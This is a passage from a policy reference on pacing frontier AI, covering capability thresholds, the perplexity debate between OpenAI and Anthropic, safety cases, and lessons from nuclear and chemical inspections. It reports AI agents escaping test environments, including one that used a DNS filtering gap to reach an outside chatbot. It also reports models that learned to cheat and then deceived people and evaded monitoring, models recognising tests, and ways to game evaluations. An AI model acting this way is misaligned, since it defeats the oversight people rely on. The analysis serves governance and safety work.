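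AI most resembles the ozone problem in having few producers. A small number of companies build frontier systems, and even fewer make the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore regulate these producers directly and restrict chip sales to countries outside an agreement. This advantage weakens once a company releases a model for anyone to download, because copies can remain in use for years, much as old refrigerators kept leaking CFCs long after factories stopped producing the chemicals.

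Chemists could show in a laboratory how chlorine breaks down ozone, but the cause of the danger from AI is only partly known. People know which companies build the systems, and the Hugging Face incident showed one way training can go wrong, but researchers can't yet say which property of a model makes it dangerous. A regulator therefore wouldn't know exactly what to restrict.

People disagree about whether AI has safer substitutes. If Anthony Aguirre is right about controllable tools, AI companies could sell safer products, as DuPont did. But refrigerator buyers don't care which gas keeps their food cold, whereas AI customers pay for capability, which may itself be the source of the danger. DuPont's history suggests that companies won't try very hard to find substitutes until they expect a limit.

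The largest difference is that AI risk has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of emissions. Computing power is countable, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but that too measures capability rather than harm. AI also changes faster than chemicals do. Three years passed between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and its first major tightening, while an AI limit might need revision several times a year. Governments could copy the ozone system's power to make such revisions binding without a new treaty, which may be its most valuable feature for AI.

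### When the indicator replaces the aim

The 1.5°C limit is about as clear as a global limit can be, but the world is still going to exceed it. Having a clear limit made the failure easy to see, but it didn't settle who had to cut emissions or give anyone the power to enforce the cuts. An AI agreement with a precise capability threshold would fail in the same way if it let each company or country decide its own obligations.

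People can also come to care more about a limit than about what it was meant to protect. The ICJ recalled that even 1.5°C of warming is not safe for most nations and ecosystems, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, though people often describe it as the edge of safety. Rogelj notes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends. Judging countries only by whether they meet their pledges would therefore favor those that pledged least.

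Accounting rules can have a similar effect. Forster and colleagues estimated global emissions in 2023 at 56.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but national inventories totalled only 45.7 billion. The main reason is that countries may count the growth of their managed forests as a removal, including growth caused only by the extra carbon dioxide in the air. A country could therefore report net zero emissions while still warming the planet.

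The worst case involved HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Per tonne, it warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as carbon dioxide, so under the Kyoto Protocol factories in developing countries could earn valuable credits by destroying it. Some factories then produced more HFC-23 so that they could destroy more, which made the indicator, tonnes destroyed, look excellent. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

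The ozone treaty had a milder version of this problem. Its parties judged substitutes by how little ozone they destroyed, and by that measure hydrofluorocarbons were ideal. But hydrofluorocarbons are also powerful greenhouse gases. The parties noticed the mistake because other scientists were measuring the climate, and in 2016 they had to amend the treaty to reduce these gases as well.

AI regulators will need a similar second check, because developers can train a model to do well on whatever test decides its release. If serious incidents become more common while every company stays below its capability threshold, the threshold is too high or is based on the wrong measure. To detect this, regulators would have to count incidents separately from the tests, starting before the threshold takes effect to have a baseline.

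## Setting conditions for each advance in AI capability

A capability limit changes what developers do only if they must stop and prove something when they reach it. The Call for Control would have states meet when a system crosses a capability threshold. A gate requires more than a meeting, and its designers have to settle five things before the first model reaches it: the indicator, the threshold, the evidence a developer must then produce, who decides whether that evidence is good enough, and what happens to the model if it isn't.

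The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of leading AI companies, describes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. In a hypothetical case, 10% succeed unaided and the developer has set its threshold at 20%. If 26% of the novices with the model succeed, the developer has to show that its safeguards would stop a real attacker from getting that help, for instance by paying specialists to try to bypass them. A review board then decides whether the model can be released. If the specialists got past the safeguards, the model stays off the market until the developer has repaired them or removed the knowledge from the model.

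Several developers have published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and link them to decisions about building or releasing a model. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research, calls such promises if-then commitments. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. But the commitments depend on accurate measurement, and every available indicator has a serious gap.

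### Compute, tasks and automated research

*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models above 10^26. Compute is especially useful as a threshold because developers know it before training starts, so a condition can block a dangerous system before anyone builds it.

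Better software keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, a trend that the research group Epoch AI tracks. If improvements cut the compute needed by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A fixed compute threshold therefore allows more capable models each year.

*Task evaluations* measure what a finished model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, rates each software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It then reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Weeks earlier, she had forecast about 24 hours for the end of the year. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66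 hours, because the test suite contained too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. Nobody could have applied a rule to stop at 24 hours, since the model's true time horizon might have been about a quarter of that limit or well above it.

Evaluators can also only find what they look for, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

*Research automation* measures how much AI speeds up the building of better AI, which is the danger that worried the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. METR studied it inside Anthropic in October 2026. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the findings. This indicator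 comes closest to the danger and is the hardest to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust as a result.

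### How perplexity works

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, over a text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

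perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text begins "The dog" and continues "barked at strangers". A model gives "barked" a probability of 1/4, "at" 1/2 and "strangers" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

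Developers usually call log-perplexity the *loss*, because the goal of *pretraining* is to reduce it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. *Reinforcement learning* comes next, and in it the model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI's figures measure only the pretrained model.

### Pachocki's proposal and OpenAI's two principles

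OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for perplexity as a measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast body of text. The argument has some merit, since following the mathematics helps a model predict the next line of a correct proof. If new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, then perplexity tracks the source of all of them, including those nobody has thought to test.

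Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, which companies rarely do, for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the scores with a line that bends once. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend may come from how OpenAI measured, and the company admits that its sample is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the measurement explains the bend but doesn't rule it out.

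Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the figures are natural logarithms, as is usual. OpenAI's models stayed near 0.90 for most of 2023 to 2025. Going from 0.90 to 0.69 would take nine and a half years at the old rate and sixteen months at the new one.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag signs of misconduct. He expects today's auditing methods to become less effective as models improve,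 and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

This proposal has an indicator, a rough threshold and a type of evidence, but the connection between them is weak. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the capabilities at 0.69 will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. To set a limit on biological risk, people can start from a tolerable chance of disaster and work back to a level of skill. Nobody can yet do that for a perplexity score, so the first limit would be a precaution set without such a calculation.

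On 30 November the company's leaders turned the idea into policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The statement has two principles:

1. The limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people should evolve. According to Constantin, they could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
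2. A developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it goes beyond each successive capability threshold.

Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but fair to the first, because a limit that can always evolve doesn't bind anyone until someone writes down its current value.

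### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he objects to basing a limit on loss because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

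His evidence for the first objection compares loss with AECI, an internal Anthropic index that combines many capability tests into one score. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports these figures from it:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

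The three models in the top rows predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI gave it far more reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit, which OpenAI now proposes, would have barely constrained the company for most of that time.

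A developer could easily game the measure by making its model give a tenth of its probability to random tokens during testing. Every correct token would keep at least nine tenths of its old probability, so the log-perplexity would rise by up to 0.105, enough to hide eight months of progress at the 2026 rate. The developer could then restore the original model after testing. Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Davidmanheim's post that a developer can raise perplexity while hardly hurting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures are easier to game, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its own score.

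Even honest companies would have trouble comparing perplexity scores, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model gives "strangers" a probability of 1/4 as a single token, and another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, they have predicted the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct, and it is, by measuring loss per character instead of per token. A shared limit would also require testing every model on the same text, which no company could have trained on.

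I think Kaplan's third objection is the most important. If only pretraining counts towards the limit, companies will put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, where a model learns to get rewards by whatever means work. In a 2025 study that the Chinese article recounts, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, though they weren't trained to do so. The UN panel had a similar worry about the Hugging Face agents. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore slow pretraining, which is safer, and speed up the reinforcement learning that produces the worst behaviour.

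OpenAI can answer much of this by pointing out that Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements" from the start. Kaplan's position on indicators is similar. He wants a pacing regime to consider overall capability after training and models' tendency to evade monitoring.

They differ more on monitoring, where Pachocki expects current methods to degrade. According to a passage from Kaplan's article, quoted in the discussion under *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), monitoring has so far kept working as long as the monitors become more capable along with the models. A developer could satisfy OpenAI's first gate by improving its existing monitors if Kaplan is right, but would have to wait for a new method to be invented if Pachocki is right. How long everyone would have to wait to pass the gate depends mostly on which of them is right.

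An index of overall capability is also difficult to use as a threshold, because organisations can score the same model differently. Lifland notes that Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index, while a commenter under his post says Epoch AI rates it 173. The model would exceed a threshold of 175 on Anthropic's score but not on Epoch AI's. An agreement would need to name the index, its version and the organisation that runs it.

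### A safety case for one claim

When a model reaches a threshold, the developer needs a way to show that going ahead is safe. A safety case does this by breaking a claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. Here is a short safety case for an agent that a company wants to test.

**Claim:** during testing, the agent will not get access to any computer outside the test environment.

1. The environment blocks every route out. *Evidence:* 3,000 test runs without an escape.
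2. If the agent finds a route anyway, a monitor will notice and staff will cut it off before it does harm. *Evidence:* in drills, the monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes within 15 minutes.
3. The agent has little inclination to try. *Evidence:* its training penalised escapes, and it attempted none in the final week.

It looks solid, but each step could fail. If 3,000 runs produce no escapes, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 100,000 runs a month, that could still mean up to about 100 escapes a month. Much lower rates can also matter. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached real outside systems, or about 1 in 47,000. If escapes happened at random at that rate, a trial of 3,000 runs would show none 94% of the time.

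They happened because someone had misconfigured the network isolation in an outside partner's test environment. This is worse for the argument than if they had happened at random, because the developer can run a million tests in a correctly built environment and learn nothing about what happens in a badly built one. "Every route" in step 1 covers only the routes that somebody thought of.

Step 2 relies on drills designed by people, and a capable agent may not escape the way people would. Fifteen minutes is also plenty of time to send out stolen data. In step 3, a week without incidents may show only that the agent behaved well because it had learned which weeks the testers were watching.

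The claim is also narrow, because it covers only testing. It would not justify releasing the agent to customers, whose computers it would be meant to use. A reviewer should compare a safety case's main claim with the decision it is meant to justify. The reviewer should also ask the developer what finding would make it withdraw the case, because a case that no finding could overturn is not evidence of safety.

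### What developers must do before release

Company frameworks contain the most detailed conditions for advancing AI capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards before release for models with dangerous capabilities rated High, and also during development for those rated Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But OpenAI wrote the framework, applies it and can change it.

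Under the EU's code of practice, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must report to the Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company has to justify its decision to go ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring a safety case. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval first, though under the AI Act the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

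California's law, as signed in September 2025, relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that year, which would have forbidden the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law.

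In this reference's terms, the laws contain thresholds but few gates, so a developer that publishes an honest and alarming report can generally still release the model. The laws still have some value because they make it harder to release a dangerous model quietly, and customers, insurers and courts will read the reports.

Conditions that apply only at release can also come too late. The Hugging Face agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Lifland noticed that Kaplan's article mentions an unreleased Anthropic model that scores 186.3, seven points above the best public model. Companies use their most capable systems internally for months before release, often to build the next ones. To cover these systems, the conditions would have to apply before internal use, or before training.

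### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has twice paused its most advanced work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August, after the Hugging Face incident, and moved resources into safety. OpenAI then improved the security of its test environments, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that those improvements were insufficient.

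According to 北京商报, an agent assigned to find information tried to reach a search engine directly on 20 September and failed. It then found that its environment did not properly filter DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot outside. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the one in July, but announced on 25 September that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest generation of models, along with any internal use in which those models operated other software. ChatGPT and the company's services for developers kept running.

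The company also scrapped the training run in which the agent had escaped despite rewards that penalised such escapes. OpenAI said it would start a new run with more measures to align the model.

In several respects this is what a gate should do. The alarm worked, somebody with authority acted on it within days, and the company threw away expensive work even though the incident had done little damage. In November OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. A commenter under Lifland's post estimates that Anthropic's best internal models gain about two points a month on its index. At that pace, a month's pause would set a company back by roughly a third of the gap between Anthropic's unreleased model and its best public one. OpenAI could absorb that delay, but it is less clear whether it would accept a year's pause with a rival about to overtake it.

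OpenAI's September pause falls short as a model for others in two ways. It began only after an escape, when containment had already failed, and OpenAI itself decided what would be enough to start again. The pause shows that a leading company can stop, which people had often called unrealistic, but a rule would have to specify when a company must do so.

After the three escapes by Claude models, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. OpenAI has said it may pause again as capabilities increase.

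### How gates fail

Companies can rewrite a threshold when they get close to it. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with a weaker commitment that depends partly on what competitors do. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies can argue that stopping alone achieves little, and they may be right, but then Anthropic's original promise was never as firm as it sounded. Revising a threshold is reasonable when the science changes, and the timing of a revision can help show whether that is the reason. If a company relaxes a rule when no launch is near, it has probably learned something new, but if it does so weeks before a launch, its new model has probably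 reached the threshold.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, the newsletter Understanding AI traces the best scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If a regulator had set a threshold at 95% in 2020, models would still not have reached it, despite their progress.

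This has now happened to much harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update on the skills that matter for automating AI research, reported that those skills are also getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success takes judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives two examples. Models produced no new evaluations that METR's staff considered useful when asked to design some, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

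That is some comfort to anyone worried about fully automated research, but it makes a gate harder to run. Reinforcement learning improves models fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest to use in a test. A threshold based on such tasks may overstate how close a model is to replacing researchers. Testing judgement properly takes expert graders and a lot of time, but a new model comes out every couple of months.

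*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify a release partly by showing that the model is not capable enough to pose more than a certain risk. When the model passes every test they have, they can no longer show that. They then have to rely on safeguards, so the justification for release depends entirely on safety cases like the one above.

Companies can also shift development to areas nobody is measuring, as they did when they turned from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The sign of such a shift is an indicator that stays flat while AI improves in other ways. Research is the largest unmeasured area. Stein-Perlman objects that limits on finished models leave companies free to keep discovering better methods. When the pause ends, or when someone steals the methods, everything the companies learned in the meantime could cause a sudden jump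 in capability.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest way to deal with companies rewriting their thresholds is to delay when the changes take effect. A company could promise that any relaxed threshold will apply only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change, and publish how its current models do under both the old and new thresholds. It could still relax its thresholds, but not for a model it is about to sell.

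Several indicators together are harder to evade than one, if any of them can block an advance. Suppose each of three indicators misses one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 125. But adding indicators also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly stops one safe model in ten, together they will stop 27% of safe models, and companies will object. In practice their mistakes are related, so the protection is weaker than this calculation suggests. It would help to choose indicators with different weaknesses, such as compute before training, perplexity after pretraining, and task evaluations and escape attempts after reinforcement learning.

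*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests replacing tests that have become too easy with problems that nobody has solved yet. Models can't max out such a test as they did MMLU. But a model that fails to solve an open problem in mathematics may still be able to break into a bank, so failure is weak evidence of safety. Evaluators would do better to replace a test while models still fail half of it, and to act as if the upper end were true when a confidence interval is wide. Using the upper end, Opus 4.6 would have counted as a 66-hour model.

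Stein-Perlman would rather base pacing on caps on compute than on capability, and his second choice is a required lag before deployment. Under either rule, regulators wouldn't have to decide which models are dangerous, but harmless models would be held back along with harmful ones. Better software also makes a compute cap less effective, though a cap on all the compute a company uses, including for research experiments, would at least slow the discovery of new methods. Davidmanheim thinks all training should stop first, until developers have agreed on rules, which is the safest order but also the hardest to get anyone to accept.

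### Plan A: a path written out to 2040

Most proposals set conditions for only one advance in AI capability. An exception is Plan A, which Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues present in *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy supplements from the AI Futures Project. The group earlier wrote *AI 2027*, in which the race to superintelligence ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They recommend Plan A instead, but say they don't expect it to happen.

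In the scenario, the race continues until 2029, when the United States and China agree to end it. AI research then becomes public everywhere, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all scale up slowly together, reaching superintelligence in 2040.

The arrangement depends on two conditions. The first is total transparency about AI research, so that every government can see what is going on and enforce the guardrails. The second is mutually assured compute destruction, named after the nuclear doctrine of the Cold War. If each side can destroy the other's AI computing power, neither has much to gain from secretly racing for the lead. Supplements cover verification, covert projects, security and the strategy for scaling capabilities.

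The plan rests on several assumptions that a reader may or may not share:

- Companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years.
- Whoever is ahead will not have much of a lead and will not slow down alone.
- If the race goes on, people will lose effective control of their AI systems as these become superintelligent.
- Even if the companies did align their systems, a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, with the option of taking over.

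Good safety conditions at the leading companies might be enough for someone who doesn't object to a single winner. But the plan is also meant to prevent that outcome, so it calls for dozens of companies at the frontier. That would look reckless if loss of control were the only danger. Public research has a similar drawback, since it also helps anyone running a covert project outside the deal. The whole plan therefore depends on governments finding such projects, which is not certain.

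Its dates are also open to doubt. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were already advancing twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz warned in response that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, an agreement in 2029 comes too late. The authors chose 2029 because a scenario needs a date, and they would like something similar much sooner. Even in their scenario, governments carry out the plan imperfectly and "only in the nick of time".

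Waiting until 2040 would also do harm. At today's rate, about 680 million people will die between 2029 and 2040, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. But Plan A does not halt AI in the meantime, so weaker systems could still produce some cures.

The authors' method may stay useful longer than their timetable. They test a policy by writing a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, and they believe that most AI proposals fail this test. OpenAI's common limits could be tested the same way. The story would have to explain why a company with a finished model, a nervous board and a rival two months behind would stop when it learns that its score is 0.69.

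## Checking that commitments are kept

A company whose model scores 0.69 would find it easier to stop if it were sure its rival had stopped too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* commented that this is "obviously not going to happen". Nuclear inspectors have given hostile governments this kind of assurance about each other for more than fifty years, and AI inspectors could learn from their methods and failures.

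### How nuclear safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises not to divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can't examine its intentions, so the IAEA checks whether the material is where the country recorded it. The country declares its plutonium and uranium, records every movement and lets inspectors compare the records with what they find. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.

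To plan these inspections, the IAEA had to decide how much missing material matters. It calls this amount a *significant quantity* and defines it as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This definition is more cautious than the amount needed for one bomb, which is how people often read it. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a significant quantity of it contains 25 kg of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb, the figure is 75 kg, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

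The IAEA also had to decide how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. It started from the time a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb components, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the resulting deadlines determine how often inspectors visit. A document from the NRC lists them:

- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use
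- three months for the same materials inside spent reactor fuel, which is dangerously radioactive and needs chemical separation first
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor

### Balancing a plutonium plant's books

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium, and inspectors check its books once a year.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Measured at the start of the year | 400 |
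| Received during the year | + 1,200 |
| Shipped out during the year | − 1,150 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 450 |
| Measured at the end of the year | 446 |
| Unaccounted for | 4 |

The missing 4 kg may not have been stolen, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement has a small error. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 6 kg, or half a percent of what the plant received, which is realistic for such a plant. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 10 kg, they will have a false alarm about one year in twenty. But if someone took 8 kg, a full significant quantity, the alarm would go off less than 40% of the time. The chance of an alarm would reach 95% only if about 20 kg were taken.

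The IAEA therefore supplements the bookkeeping at large plants with cameras, seals and more frequent checks. A finding of "no diversion" always comes with a detection limit, which readers need to know to judge the finding.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and confirmed that the declared material was in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of it was in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had not been entitled to enter on routine visits.

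The IAEA had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had hardly checked whether it was complete. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol to deal with this. A country that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust that can contain traces of undeclared enrichment. They also compare the declarations and their own findings with satellite images and trade records. The protocol is voluntary, but by 2021 the IAEA counted 136 countries that had it in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The IAEA also complained that funding had not kept up with demand.

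The IAEA limits its yearly conclusions to what its inspectors could check. For a country without the protocol, it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If a country has the protocol and the agency finds no sign of anything undeclared, it can eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material did. The conclusions are weakest for countries with nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the finding for the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain covers only "selected facilities", under agreements those countries offered voluntarily.

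AI would need the reverse, because an agreement that inspected the United States and China lightly would miss most of the danger.

### Iran in 2026

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, inspectors had a good idea of how much enriched uranium Iran held. They put the part closest to weapons grade at 440.9 kg, but the IAEA can no longer establish its size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). This uranium was enriched to about 60%, so it contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but they have not seen this stock for almost eighteen months.

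Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Murphy reported from the IAEA's November board meeting that inspectors inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran has also never let anyone inspect an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026) and doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

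Iran cites its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear work (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that holding Iran responsible for the gap in monitoring meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has some grounds for this worry. Attackers hit its nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026, and any government would hesitate to reveal where its uranium is while someone might bomb it.

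Even if Iran fears attack, it must still account for the material. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that access is "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). The agency has since suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The bombing has badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but it has also left the world knowing less about the uranium.

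### Destroying chemical weapons under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the nuclear treaty by banning a whole class of weapon for everyone. Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, stayed at the destruction plants while they were running and checked what went in. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

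People have used chemical weapons despite the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it.

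In both countries the inspectors had correctly confirmed that the declared agents were gone, but they could not confirm that the declarations were complete. Chemists who have made a nerve agent once can also make it again. Chlorine is an even harder case because waterworks everywhere need it. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member country, but no government made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years.

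An agreement to delete a dangerous AI model would have the same weakness. Witnesses could watch a company erase the files, but they wouldn't know whether another copy existed or how soon the same engineers could train a replacement.

### A significant quantity of chips

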